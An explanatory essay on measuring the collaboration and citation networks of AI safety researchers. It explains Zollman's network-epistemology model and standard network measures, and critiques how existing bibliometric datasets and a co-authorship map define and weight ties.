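# Measuring the communication and citation network of AI safety research

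## What the models need to know about a research community

AI safety research is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that do what people intend and do not cause serious harm. Researchers work in universities, companies and non-profits, and they publish in journals, at conferences, as preprints (papers released before peer review) and on internet forums. As in any field, each researcher learns of some colleagues' results and misses others. A network can represent this pattern, with researchers as nodes and ties joining those who have some relationship. The chapter *Social network structure* gives co-authorship as an example.

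Philosophers and economists are interested in research networks partly because of a surprising result from network epistemology, the study of how social networks affect what people believe. Simulations in this field show that a group of researchers can be better at finding the truth when its members see less of one another's work. Whether a similar effect could occur in AI safety depends on how densely its researchers communicate, which several groups have tried to measure from co-authored papers, citations, texts and forum threads. Judging these measurements requires a fairly exact understanding of the inputs the simulations need.

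### A model of scientists who stop looking

The model comes from economics. *Learning from Neighbours* (Bala and Goyal, 1998) studies people who do not know how well their possible actions will turn out, and who learn from their own past results and those of their neighbours. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) applies the model to scientists choosing between research methods. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor, 2017) illustrates it with doctors who have all long prescribed drug X and know how often it works. Then a company brings out drug Y, and each doctor has to decide which of the two to prescribe while the evidence on Y is still coming in.

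Stated more formally, the old method succeeds with probability 0.5. The new one succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, and the simulated scientists (the agents) do not know which. Each agent holds a credence, a number between 0 and 1, which is the probability she gives to the new method's being the better one. The simulation runs in rounds. In each round an agent uses the new method if her credence is above 0.5 and the old one if it is below, tries it n times, and counts the successes. She also sees the counts of the agents with whom she has a tie. Then she revises her credence by Bayes' rule, which in its handiest form reads

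new odds = old odds × P(results if the new method is better) / P(results if it is worse).

Trials of the old method succeed half the time under either hypothesis, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The group therefore gets evidence about the new method only while somebody is using it. Once every credence has fallen below 0.5, nobody uses the new method and no later round can change anyone's mind, so the group never returns to it, even if it is better.

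Zollman states that the trap requires two conditions. First, the scientists must produce their own evidence by choosing what to work on, because passive observers would keep receiving evidence about the abandoned method. Second, the old method must be so well understood that scientists learn nothing about the new method from working on it.

A single update can easily lead a competent agent to abandon the new method even when it is better. Take ε = 0.1, so that the new method succeeds either 60% of the time (the first hypothesis) or 40% (the second), and suppose an agent gives these hypotheses credences of 0.6 and 0.4. She expects the new method to succeed at a rate of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, slightly better than the old method's 0.5, so she tries it ten times. Four trials succeed. A run of four successes and six failures has probability 0.6⁴ × 0.4⁶ under the first hypothesis and 0.4⁴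 × 0.6⁶ under the second, a ratio of (0.4/0.6)² = 4/9. Her odds on the first hypothesis therefore fall from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 1.5 × 4/9 = 2/3, a credence of 0.4. The new method's expected success rate is now 0.48, so she goes back to the old one.

She has made no mistake. A method that succeeds 60% of the time will yield four or fewer successes in ten trials about one time in six. On its own, this evidence would leave anybody whose credence was below about 0.69 with a credence below 0.5. The effect on the group depends on who else sees those ten trials. In a complete network of ten agents, where everyone has a tie to everyone, the result reaches all nine colleagues. In a ring, where each agent has a tie only to the agents on either side, it reaches only the tester's two neighbours and doesn't change what the other seven believe. Other agents' results arrive in the same round and may outweigh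 the bad batch, but they may also be bad.

This happens in the example Zollman uses to introduce the problem. Four medical researchers assign probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 to a new treatment being better than the old one. The two who think it is probably better test it. It is better, but both experiments come out mildly against it. Each result had probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. After all four meet and share results, their probabilities fall to roughly 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are below 0.5, so nobody tests the treatment again. The chance of two such misleading results was 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so this outcome is not far-fetched. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56 and she would have run a second experiment.

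### Ring, wheel and complete network

Zollman reports that Bala and Goyal had already found something similar for infinite populations. If infinitely many agents stand in a line and each sees only the agents to her left and right, the population is sure to settle on the better action, under mild assumptions about the agents' initial beliefs. This is no longer guaranteed if everybody also sees the same few agents, called a "royal family", because any misleading results they get reach the entire line at once.

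But adding the royal family both increases the number of ties and distributes them unequally. To find out which change causes the harm, and whether anything similar happens in groups of realistic size, Zollman simulated three finite networks. The ring, which he calls a cycle, is the finite counterpart of the line. The wheel adds one agent at the hub with a tie to everyone in the ring, who acts as a royal family of one. In the complete network, every agent has a tie to every other. He made the new method the better one, drew the initial credences at random, and stopped a run when either every agent was using the old method or every agent held a credence above 0.9999 that the new one was better. He ran the simulation 10,000 times for each network and group size.

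Rosenstock and colleagues use groups of three to ten agents, n = 1,000 trials per agent per round, and success rates of 0.5 for the old method and 0.501 for the new. The agents don't know whether the new method's rate is 0.501 or 0.499, and the two are very hard to tell apart. A batch of 1,000 trials of the better method has 501 expected successes, with a standard deviation of about 16. Around 46% of batches will therefore have fewer than 500 successes and count as evidence against it. An ordinary batch with 485 successes lowers an agent's credence that the new method is better from 0.52 to 0.49, and the agent stops testing it.

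At every group size that Zollman tried, the ring ended up with the better method most often, the wheel came second, and the complete network was the least reliable. The complete network has no hub, so its result suggested that inequality in the number of ties was not the cause of poor performance. He then ran every possible network of three to six agents 10,000 times each. Among the networks of six, density (the number of ties divided by the number possible) predicted success better than any other common statistic, and sparser networks succeeded more often. How unequally the ties were distributed had no correlation with success.

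The more reliable networks were slower. Groups that got the right answer did so in far fewer rounds in the complete network than in the ring, and the wheel again fell in between. Over all networks of six agents, the chance of success lay roughly between 0.8 and 0.9, while the average time to success ran from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. A gain of a few percentage points in reliability could therefore take several times as many rounds. Removing any single tie would split four of the five most reliable networks in two, while the five fastest are all complete or nearly so. The model more or less implies that a group in a hurry should choose a denser network than a group that must not err. When the old method is really the better one, however, every network gets the right answer in the end, and the number of ties affects only how soon.

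Sharing more data can make a group worse because its members' errors then coincide. In a ring of ten, each agent updates on at most three batches of data a round, her own and two others. In a complete network of ten she updates on all ten, so she is better informed, but so does everyone else. When the pooled data mislead, everybody who was wavering therefore stops testing in the same round. Zollman compared complete six-agent networks with the most reliable six-agent network and found that about four times as many agents switched methods after disappointing results in the complete one. When only one agent was still testing the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have none testing it in the next round.

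Rosenstock and colleagues named the sparse network's advantage the Zollman effect and found that it occurs only when the problem is hard, the group is small and the data come in small batches.

Sparse ties help because they keep both methods in use for longer. Zollman later named the desirable condition transient diversity. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* defines it as parallel exploration of rival theories that lasts long enough for the community to identify the best one and converge on it. A group that stops exploring too early may drop the better theory after a few bad batches, while in a group that never stops, some members stay with the worse theory even after there is enough evidence to reject it.

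This definition of transient diversity doesn't mention networks, and limited communication is only one possible cause. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* lists sparse networks, noise in transmission, and behavioural inertia. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of the field, adds unreasonably strong initial opinions, confirmation bias, and a habit of ignoring certain subcommunities. A densely connected group of stubborn people might therefore maintain rival ideas, while a sparse network whose members all started with the same opinion would have no diversity to preserve. Data on ties alone can show whether one possible cause of transient diversity is present, but not whether the community has transient diversity.

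### The measures

Zollman specified his networks himself, so he knew their exact structure. Anyone who studies a real community has to describe its network with a few numbers, and several of these are easy to misread. Below, N is the number of nodes and m is the number of ties. The examples are a ring, a wheel and a complete network, each with ten nodes.

Density is the number of ties, m, divided by the number of possible ties, N(N − 1)/2. Ten nodes allow 45 ties. The ring has 10, the wheel 18 and the complete network all 45, so their densities are 0.22, 0.40 and 1. Comparing the densities of networks of different sizes can be misleading. Each node in a ring of 1,000 has two neighbours, as in the ring of ten, but the density is 0.002.

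The clustering coefficient is the share of cases in which two neighbours of a node are also tied to each other. It equals three times the number of triangles divided by the number of connected triples, where a triple is a node and two of its neighbours. The ring has no triangles and scores 0. The wheel has 9 triangles and 63 triples, so its coefficient is 27/63 = 0.43. A second version calculates the share for each node and then averages over the nodes, which gives 0.63 for the same wheel. A reported value therefore means little without knowing which version the researchers used. Zollman tried both and found that clustering was the only statistic that significantly improved on density as a predictor of success. The first version predicted success very slightly better than the second, and less clustered networks were more reliable.

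The path length between two nodes is the smallest number of ties one must follow to get from one to the other, and the average path length is the mean over all pairs. In the wheel, 18 pairs are one step apart and the other 27 are two steps apart by way of the hub, so the average is (18 + 54)/45 = 1.6. In the ring, it is 2.8. In Zollman's model an agent passes on only her own results, so a short average path length does not mean that evidence travels quickly through the network. Data from two steps away never reach an agent and can influence her only by changing what the agent in between decides to test. She then draws conclusions only from the results of that test, not from her colleague's choice of method.

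A component is a set of nodes that can all reach one another along ties and cannot reach any node outside it. The size of the largest one, called the giant component, is usually given as a share of all nodes, N₁/N, where N₁ is the number of nodes in it and N is the total. If ten researchers form one ring of seven and a separate ring of three, there are two components and the share is 0.7.

In the model, it matters whether a network is connected, which is separate from how dense it is. Bala and Goyal proved that everyone in a connected society obtains the same payoff in the long run, so if the actions differ in payoff, everyone chooses the same one. Two separate components can disagree forever. The number of ties affects whether the shared choice is the right one, and networks with very different numbers of ties can all be connected. The ring of ten is a single component with a giant-component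 share of 1, the same as the complete network, but it has less than a quarter of the ties. In the extreme case, the four very reliable six-agent networks that would become disconnected if they lost any tie are each a single component with 5 of the 15 possible ties, the fewest that can connect six nodes. A study that finds that most researchers in a field belong to one giant component therefore shows that results could in principle spread throughout that component, but not whether the field resembles Zollman's best network or his worst.

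Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. It is the sum, over all pairs of other nodes, of the share of each pair's shortest paths that run through the node. To compare networks, one can divide this sum by the number of such pairs, (N − 1)(N − 2)/2. In a chain A–B–C, node B has betweenness 1 and the two ends have 0. In the wheel, the hub scores 22.5 out of 36, or 0.63. Ideas may have to pass through a person with high betweenness, who is perhaps a broker between groups. In Zollman's analysis, however, a hub did harm only through the ties it added.

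| | Ring | Wheel | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | 10 | 18 | 45 |
| Density | 0.22 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Clustering coefficient (triangles over triples) | 0 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Average path length | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Share of nodes in the giant component | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest betweenness of any node | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0 |

The two remaining measures require nodes to belong to groups, such as fields, institutions or schools of thought. Homophily is the tendency of people to interact with others like themselves, measured here as the share of ties that join members of the same group, m_same/m. If two groups are triangles joined by one tie, six of the seven ties are internal and homophily is 0.86. Group sizes alone can produce a high value. If nine out of ten researchers belong to one group and everybody has a tie to everybody, 36 of the 45 ties are internal and homophily is 0.8, although nobody has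 avoided anyone.

Modularity corrects for this by subtracting the share of ties expected by chance. Let m be the total number of ties, m_c the number inside group c, and d_c the total number of tie ends at the group's members. If every node kept its number of ties but had random partners, the expected share of ties inside the group would be about (d_c/2m)². Modularity is the sum of m_c/m − (d_c/2m)² over all groups. For the two triangles, it is 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36.

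A modularity value still needs a comparison. Researchers often use an algorithm to find the division into groups that gives the highest modularity, and such a search will find groups in almost any network. Dividing the ring of ten into stretches of three, three and four neighbours gives a modularity of 0.7 − 0.34 = 0.36, the same as for the two triangles, even though the ring has no groups. The usual remedy is to run the same search on a null model, a randomised version of the network, to see how high a modularity arises by chance.

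### Who receives whose evidence

All these numbers describe whichever ties someone chose to draw, but in the simulations a tie has a precise meaning. E(i, j, t) is the number of agent j's trials that agent i takes into account in round t. It equals n, the whole batch, if i and j have a tie, and 0 if they don't. It is the same in both directions and in every round, because agents read all the data their ties give them, trust it and receive it without delay. The values of E for all pairs and rounds form the exposure network, which is an input to the model.

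Later models have relaxed various assumptions of the earlier ones, which gives some idea of what a real exposure network would have to contain. Its ties would need directions, weights and dates. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) adds policy makers who listen to some or all of the scientists but influence none of them, and a famous researcher's relation to her readers is presumably similar. The agents in *Scientific Polarization* (2017) treat evidence from other agents as uncertain, so a colleague's thousand trials need not count for as much as their own. *How the structure of scientific communities could impact the public uptake* points out that peers can share and process results only so fast. Real ties also come and go, whereas most of the models in Zollman's 2025 survey hold the network fixed.

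The amount of information researchers get from one another may matter more than the exact pattern of their ties. Zollman mentions a model by the economists Ellison and Fudenberg in which people have no lasting ties and each sees a new random sample of others in every period, and the conclusion is the same. If ten researchers can all read one another's papers but each has time for only two a month, the network of available papers is complete, but the amount of information each researcher gets is closer to that in a ring.

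No database records researchers' exposure to one another's results. A bibliographic record lists who wrote a paper and what it cites, and a forum archive holds posts and replies. One can guess from these that a researcher took in someone else's results, but can't tell how much of them or when. The gap is worst for the event that matters most to the model, when an agent sees a discouraging result and gives up on a method. A researcher who does that writes no further papers on the method, so she has no reference list that would cite the result that stopped her.

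## Which papers, people and channels the data cover

Anyone mapping the network of AI safety researchers first has to decide whom to include, which sociologists call the boundary specification problem. Kossinets (2008), in *Effects of missing data in social networks*, gives the example of a study of romantic relationships at a large high school. The study covered only relationships between pupils, although more than half of the relationships pupils reported were with people who didn't attend the school. Unlike a school, AI safety has no list of members. According to ETO (the Emerging Technology Observatory, which publishes data on research in new technologies), the field also has no authoritative journal and no category of its own in the leading research repositories.

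The choice of what to include in a network can change its measures as much as a real difference in communication would. Suppose 50 alignment researchers have 490 of the 1,225 possible ties among them, a density of 0.4. An analyst then adds 50 people who study the reliability of image classifiers. They are just as closely tied to one another but have no ties to the first group. The combined network has 980 of 4,950 possible ties, so its density is about 0.2, even though the ties among the alignment researchers haven't changed.

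In Zollman's model, all the agents choose between the same two methods, so each agent's results bear on everyone else's choice. A network for testing the model would therefore consist of people working on the same problem with rival approaches. Nobody assembled the collections below with such a network in mind. Most of their makers wanted to know how large the field is, who publishes in it, or what its researchers work on.

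### Ways of drawing the boundary

The most direct method is to have people who know the field pick its papers. Almost everything on their list will belong there, but the list will be short and will leave out groups they have never heard of. Researchers therefore often use such a list as a starting point. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) took 11 papers they considered highly influential and searched for related work, which gave them 117 candidates. A keyword search of Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of scholarly literature, gave them another 2,666. After reading, they kept 383 papers in all.

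Keyword searches are easy to repeat, but their results depend heavily on the words chosen. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) searched Scopus for documents with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. It analysed 608 documents from 1995 to June 2025, about a third of them from 2024. The search excludes interpretability papers that use neither phrase in those fields, but the 20 most cited documents it found include a review of ways to estimate the state of aircraft batteries. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 preprint, is missing from those 20 even though its title contains "AI safety", presumably because Scopus didn't index it.

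Azmi and colleagues derive odd rankings from these documents. The University of Louisville and the University of Oxford share first place with 25 documents each, while Google and DeepMind have seven each. Roman Yampolskiy, who works at Louisville, is an author of 25 documents, so his work alone seems to explain the university's position.

Azmi and colleagues also mapped co-authorship, leaving out authors with fewer than two papers. They report that computer scientists wrote with ethicists or legal scholars in less than 7% of co-authored papers, and that governance papers form fairly isolated clusters with less than 10% "cross-referencing". The cross-referencing figure would be important evidence about isolation, but it is hard to interpret. Their methods section describes no network of who cites whom, only maps of co-authorship and keywords and some citation totals. They acknowledge that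 they relied on one search term and one database, and that such counts may overlook important work by people who publish little.

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, had earlier tried to get round the vocabulary problem by writing a separate query for each subfield. The query for reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits flaws in the measure of its success, required "AI" and at least one of four terms, including "wireheading". They adjusted the queries on Scopus until about 90% of sampled results were relevant, but this figure doesn't measure how many relevant papers the queries missed. They gave up on some areas, such as verifiability, because they found no query that worked.

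The study by Juric and colleagues covers 1985 to 2019 and is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much the search queries affect the number of papers found. They found 249 articles in one journal, *Expert Systems with Applications*, while the whole collection of Azmi and colleagues contains only 74 documents from before 2020.

ETO wrote a definition of the field and trained a classifier to apply it. Roughly, research counts if it aims to make AI systems do what they are meant to do in real use with few harmful side effects. The definition covers work on robustness to unusual inputs, explainability and unwanted bias, as well as alignment with human intentions. ETO usually leaves out research agendas, and work on public policy is less likely to qualify. Several otherwise separate groups may all cite the same agenda, so a citation network without agendas could look more fragmented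 than the field is.

ETO's *Documentation* describes how the classifier was built. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each as relevant or not. Other researchers labelled 256 of these again, and the two labels agreed in 75% of cases, so even people given the definition often disagreed about what AI safety is. The developers then wrote 83 rules, most of them keyword or date matches, used them to roughly label a larger set of articles, and trained the classifier on that set. In a test against the human labels, 73.1% of the articles the classifier selected were relevant (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the relevant ones (its recall).

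With this classifier, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, about 2% of all AI research. If the test results hold for the whole collection, about 32,900 of those articles are relevant and 12,100 are not, and the classifier missed another 8,300 relevant ones. The errors largely cancel in the total, which would be about 41,200 without them, but not in a network. A tie between two relevant papers appears only if the classifier found both, which happens about 0.798² = 64% of the time if its misses are independent. The 12,100 irrelevant papers also add nodes that may have few ties to the rest.

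Some studies take papers from a fixed list of venues or institutions to avoid having to search everywhere. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 at selected machine learning, language-processing and AI ethics venues. All but 63 (97.1%) appeared at the machine learning and language-processing venues, rather than the three ethics venues. The comparison of AI safety with AI ethics covered in a later section draws on twelve conferences. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) chose five companies and six American universities, sorted their papers with the help of a language model, and found 1,178 on safety and reliability. With either kind of list, researchers who publish or work elsewhere are not counted as part of the field.

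The remaining method is to follow references. In 2026 a newcomer to AI safety used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to build a database of the field's papers since 2020. Claude first found about 350 papers by searching for safety papers and existing lists of them. The next step was to collect every paper that cited at least three of these, about 8,000 in all. Claude then read and summarised the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as AI safety, and the database has since grown to nearly 4,000. Its maker says it is weighted towards work close to the starting papers, underrepresents blog posts and anything not on the preprint server arXiv, and is especially likely to be missing papers from 2020 and 2021. Readers soon noticed it had nothing from *Distill*, an online machine learning journal.

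Following references is a risky way to collect data for a study of isolation. Every paper added to the database in the second step has at least three citation ties to the starting set, so it can't be isolated in a citation network, whatever the field is really like. A group that had developed its own approach without citing the canon would never enter the database, yet a study of rival ideas most needs to find such groups. Snowball sampling is a related method that starts from a few nodes and follows their ties outwards. *Sampling node group structure of social and information networks* (2014) cites one comparison in which snowball sampling underestimated every property examined except the clustering coefficient.

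### How far the counts differ

| Collection | How a paper gets in | Period | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Keywords, plus a search starting from 11 papers | To November 2023 | 383 |
| Azmi and colleagues | Either of two phrases, in Scopus | 1995 to June 2025 | 608 |
| Strauss and colleagues | An author at one of 11 institutions | 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 |
| *Whose Safety?* | Publication at one of a set of venues | 2020 to 2025 | 2,182 |
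| Database read by Claude | Mostly citing three of about 350 papers | Since 2020 | Nearly 4,000 |
| ETO | A trained classifier | 2018 to 2023 | About 45,000 |

The periods differ, but not by enough to explain the gaps between the counts. ETO and *Whose Safety?* each cover six years, yet ETO's count is about 20 times as high. A co-authorship study discussed in the next section uses only 200 papers. These counts can't all be estimates of the same thing. If density is 0.01 in one collection and 0.05 in another, the difference might only reflect how many loosely related papers each includes.

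Even with a single method, the totals change between editions. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* put the total at about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, a year before the count of 45,000. The newest tables, which cover 2019 to 2024, list 11,829 articles with American authors. This is 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall.

The American share fell from 40% in the first edition to 30% in the second. Thirty percent of 45,000 is about 13,500, more than the 11,829 in the newest tables. The number should have risen, because the later period replaces 2018 with 2024 and ETO reports that American output grew by 66% from 2019 to 2024. Most of the drop probably comes from changes in the data. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that author affiliations are now more accurate. Anyone who used the earlier affiliations to measure how often American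 and Chinese institutions collaborate would presumably get different results today.

The author records also have gaps. In the full corpus behind ETO's counts, which covers all subjects, 21% of articles have no author data, so they add no co-authorship ties. ETO also warns that the corpus may split one author's articles among several versions of her name, which would make her appear in a network as several people, each with only some of her co-authors. Data for the most recent two years may be materially incomplete, which is a problem in a field that has grown so fast.

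### What the indexes leave out

Much AI safety discussion takes place on the internet forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh call them central platforms for certain communities, but their review excludes both forums and most preprints. Juric and colleagues noted in 2020 that a considerable amount of interesting work appeared only in blogs and their comments. They thought this made ideas harder to share and more likely to be reinvented.

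That may be true for people who rely on journals, but a post can spread an idea among forum readers within hours, and two researchers who exchange comments every week may have no tie in Scopus. A dataset of Alignment Forum posts and arXiv papers covers some of this material. A later section uses it to measure the diversity of ideas.

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems publish some of their research only on their own websites, so research indexes can miss it. OpenAlex, a large open index of research, contained no papers from Anthropic when Strauss and colleagues used it, so they collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's papers from the companies' sites. Neither company is on ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles, which includes Robert Bosch, a maker of car parts, with 93 articles and ends with the Chinese search company Baidu, with 76.

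According to Strauss and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for their safety and reliability work than any of the six universities in the study. An index that omits a company's website may therefore lack some of the papers that other researchers are most likely to have read.

Some organisations also keep research unpublished. Juric and colleagues mention that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, had decided to keep most of its work private for security reasons. There is little more recent evidence. Strauss and colleagues write that AI companies increasingly keep findings internal, and suggest that a company has commercial reasons not to publicise results that could hurt its products. They add that only the companies hold the logs of how people use their systems, reports of safety incidents, and the results of internal tests.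 A count of published papers doesn't measure how much research stays internal, and ETO says it has no way of knowing.

Unpublished research makes the exposure network lopsided. A company's staff can read everything a university publishes as well as their own colleagues' unpublished results, while university researchers see only what the company releases. An undirected tie between the two, such as a jointly written paper, doesn't show this difference. The difference may be largest for failed experiments, which are hard to publish anywhere but easy to mention to a colleague.

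Much communication outside the companies also leaves no public trace. Researchers comment on each other's drafts in shared documents, talk in private chat groups, share offices, and spend months together on fellowships. Two fellows may know about each other's abandoned projects without ever writing a paper together or citing each other.

How much the data miss this way depends on whether the private ties duplicate the public ones. Kossinets observes that people who deal with each other in one setting often do so in others, so evidence from some settings is partly redundant. If most people who share an office also write papers together, a co-authorship network will already contain most of the office ties, but if offices and fellowships mainly bring together people from different institutions who never publish jointly, the network will make the field look more divided than it is. Nobody can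 tell from the published papers alone which case is closer to the truth.

### What missing ties do to the measures

Random losses are the easiest to work out. Suppose the data miss half of all ties, and each tie is equally likely to be among them, independently of the others. The number of nodes stays the same, so the density is halved. A triangle remains only if all three of its ties do, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. A connected triple needs only two ties, so it remains with probability 1/4. On average, the clustering coefficient therefore becomes about

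3 × (triangles/8) / (triples/4) = 1/2 × (3 × triangles/triples).

A true value of 0.6 is therefore measured as 0.3. More generally, if the data contain a share p of the ties, measured density and clustering are both p times their true values. *Statistical properties of sampled networks* reports the same effect in simulations, where keeping a random sample of ties markedly lowered clustering.

Dividing both measures by p would correct them, if p were known. The giant component has no such simple correction. The ring of ten breaks into five pieces if it loses half its ties, but a complete network of ten will almost always stay in one piece after losing about half of its 45 ties. Missing data therefore distort this measure most when the real network is sparse.

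If researchers are instead missing at random, the density stays the same on average. With half of them missing, only about a quarter of the ties remain, but the number of possible pairs also falls to about a quarter. Clustering hardly changes, because triangles and triples both involve three people and so disappear at the same rate. However, each remaining researcher appears to have half as many colleagues. In Zollman's model, the number of colleagues determines how many batches of data an agent sees, so a network with the correct density can still give a badly wrong estimate of exposure.

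When a paper is missing from real data, several ties can disappear at once, because a co-authored paper ties each of its authors to all the others. Kossinets gives an example with seven people, A to G, in three groups, which we can treat as papers. A, B and C wrote the first, C, D and E the second, and D, E, F and G the third. This gives 11 ties and a clustering coefficient of 18/26 = 0.69. If the index lacks the second paper, the ties C–D and C–E disappear, but D and E are still tied through the third paper. The network then splits into a group of three and a group of four, each with every member tied to all the others, so clustering rises to 1. If the data had instead lost two of the 11 ties at random, clustering would have fallen to 0.54 on average.

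Kossinets found a similar effect after removing papers at random from a real network of 16,726 condensed-matter physicists and their 22,016 papers. As more papers go missing, an author's remaining collaborators are more likely to all come from the same paper. The network links all coauthors of a paper to each other, so measured clustering comes out too high.

This matters when reading studies of AI safety because Zollman found that less clustered networks were more reliable. A collection that lacks many papers will tend to make the field look more clustered than it is, while randomly missing private conversations would make it look less clustered. The same study may contain both errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

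The loss of a whole lab can mislead even more. For example, three labs might each have ten researchers, with a tie between every pair in the same lab. Five ties join the first lab to the second, and another five join the second to the third. The network has 145 of 435 possible ties, a density of 0.33, and all 30 researchers are in one component. If ten researchers chosen at random were missing, the density would still be 0.33 on average. But if the second lab publishes nothing, the data show 90 of 190 possible ties, a density of 0.47, and two labs with no connection between them. An analyst would conclude that the field is denser than it is and that its two halves could permanently settle on different methods. By Bala and Goyal's result, they could not do so if one method is better, because the real network is connected.

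## Co-authorship among safety researchers, universities and labs

Author lists are the easiest record of contact between researchers to collect. An analyst turns them into a network by drawing a tie between every two people who have written a paper together. A paper with n authors produces n(n − 1)/2 ties, so a two-author paper produces one tie, a five-author paper produces 10, and a 22-author paper produces 231.

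This procedure also builds clustering into the network. Any three people who share a paper form a triangle, even if two of them worked only with the third. Newman's *Who is the best connected scientist?* mapped co-authorship in physics, biomedicine and computer science from 1995 to 1999. Most of the networks had clustering coefficients between 0.3 and 0.5, but a database of high-energy physics, where papers averaged nine authors, reached 0.73. Newman compared his networks with random ones that reproduced the effect of group authorship, and attributed about half of the clustering to papers with three or more authors. He thought the rest had social causes, such as two people meeting through a shared colleague or working at the same institution.

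Co-authorship also depends on customs about who counts as an author. Newman mentions that biomedical researchers often list a colleague who only prepared the chemicals for an experiment. In Zollman's simulations, a triangle means that three agents all see one another's data, which co-authorship doesn't guarantee.

### A map of 200 papers

In 2026, social science PhD students at Columbia University published a co-authorship map of AI safety and asked readers to check its data. They hand-picked 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 to represent what people in the field regard as its canon. They began with landmark papers, followed discussions on X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, searched Google Scholar for the work of prominent researchers, and checked their selection against four expert reading lists. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

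Over 95% of the authors belong to a single component, although academics and company researchers form distinct clusters within it. Fewer than 10% of authors have more than one affiliation across the papers, but they make up over 60% of the authors above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Most of them changed jobs in mid-career. The students conclude that a small group of these authors holds the network together. They also conclude that AI safety is more a "trading zone" than a unified field, with universities, companies and non-profits exchanging knowledge, money and computing power while staying autonomous.

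The group above the 75th percentile of betweenness must be smaller than a quarter of the 1,815 authors. A quarter would be 454 people, and the 60% with several affiliations would number 272, but at most 181 authors have several affiliations. The group therefore has at most about 300 people. The likely reason is that most authors wrote only one of the 200 papers. The co-authors of someone with one paper are all directly linked to each other, so no shortest path runs through that person, whose betweenness is exactly 0. If more than three quarters of the authors score 0, everyone with a betweenness above 0 is above the 75th percentile, and a score above 0 requires at least two papers.

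A person also needs at least two papers to list different affiliations, so the two groups will overlap even if changing jobs doesn't improve a person's position. The students found the same pattern at every threshold, but raising the threshold doesn't remove the problem. A fairer test would compare people who have moved with others who have written two or more papers.

A researcher who changes employers can also connect two groups on the map that have never been in contact. If she wrote with university colleagues in 2017 and with company colleagues in 2023, the map links the two teams through her, even if she no longer talks to the first. Newman used only five years of papers so that his networks would be roughly static. The Columbia map covers eleven years, in a field where many people have changed employers.

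### How much a shared paper counts

The students gave less weight to ties from papers with many authors, so that these papers would not dominate the map. They gave each pair of authors on a paper with n authors a weight of 1/√(n − 1), which they call Newman's weighting. But Newman's own weight is 1/(n − 1). *Collaboration in sensor network research* (Pepe and Rodriguez, 2009) also uses 1/(n − 1) and credits it to Newman.

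Newman reasons that a scientist divides her time on a paper equally among her n − 1 co-authors. Her ties from that paper then add up to 1, and her ties from all papers add up to the number of papers she has written with others. In his example, two scientists share three papers, which have four, two and three authors, so their tie has a weight of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2 = 11/6, or 1.83. Under the students' rule it would be 2.28. The difference grows with the number of authors, because under the students' rule an author's ties from one paper add up to √(n − 1) instead of 1.

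| Authors on the paper | Ties | Sum of one author's ties, Newman's rule | Sum of one author's ties, students' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 45 | 1 | 3 |
| 22 | 231 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 1 | 7 |

Someone who appears once in a list of 50 authors therefore gets as much total weight as someone with seven two-author papers. The square root may be a deliberate compromise or a slip. It has no effect on the size of the largest component, which depends only on whether ties exist, but it could affect betweenness. Newman defines the length of a tie as 1 divided by its weight, so that close collaborators are near each other. A tie from a 50-author paper then has length 49 under his rule and 7 under the students'. A path through ten two-author papers has length 10 under either rule, so it is shorter than that tie under Newman's rule but longer under the students'.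 If the students used their weights to calculate betweenness, more of the shortest paths run through big papers than would under Newman's rule.

For the map of institutions, the students scored a paper with *a* authors from one institution and *b* from another as ln(1 + *ab*), because they assume that a collaboration with more points of contact is stronger. Ten authors split five and five give ln 26 = 3.26, while a split of nine and one gives ln 10 = 2.30. This rule gives large papers more weight, not less. A paper with 25 authors from each institution scores ln 626 = 6.44, about nine times as much as a paper with one from each (ln 2 = 0.69). But nine separate small projects would probably give two institutions more chances to learn of each other's results than one large project.

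### What one large component implies

A network in one piece can still be sparse, as the ring is, so the large component does not establish the students' conclusion that the community is densely connected. If 200 papers with ten authors each were placed in a row, and each shared exactly one author with the next, they would have 1,801 authors, almost as many as the real corpus, all in one component. Only about 0.6% of the possible ties would exist, and the people at the two ends would be 200 steps apart. Removing any one of the 199 shared authors would split the network in two. The clustering coefficient would be 0.82, entirely because of trios who share a paper.

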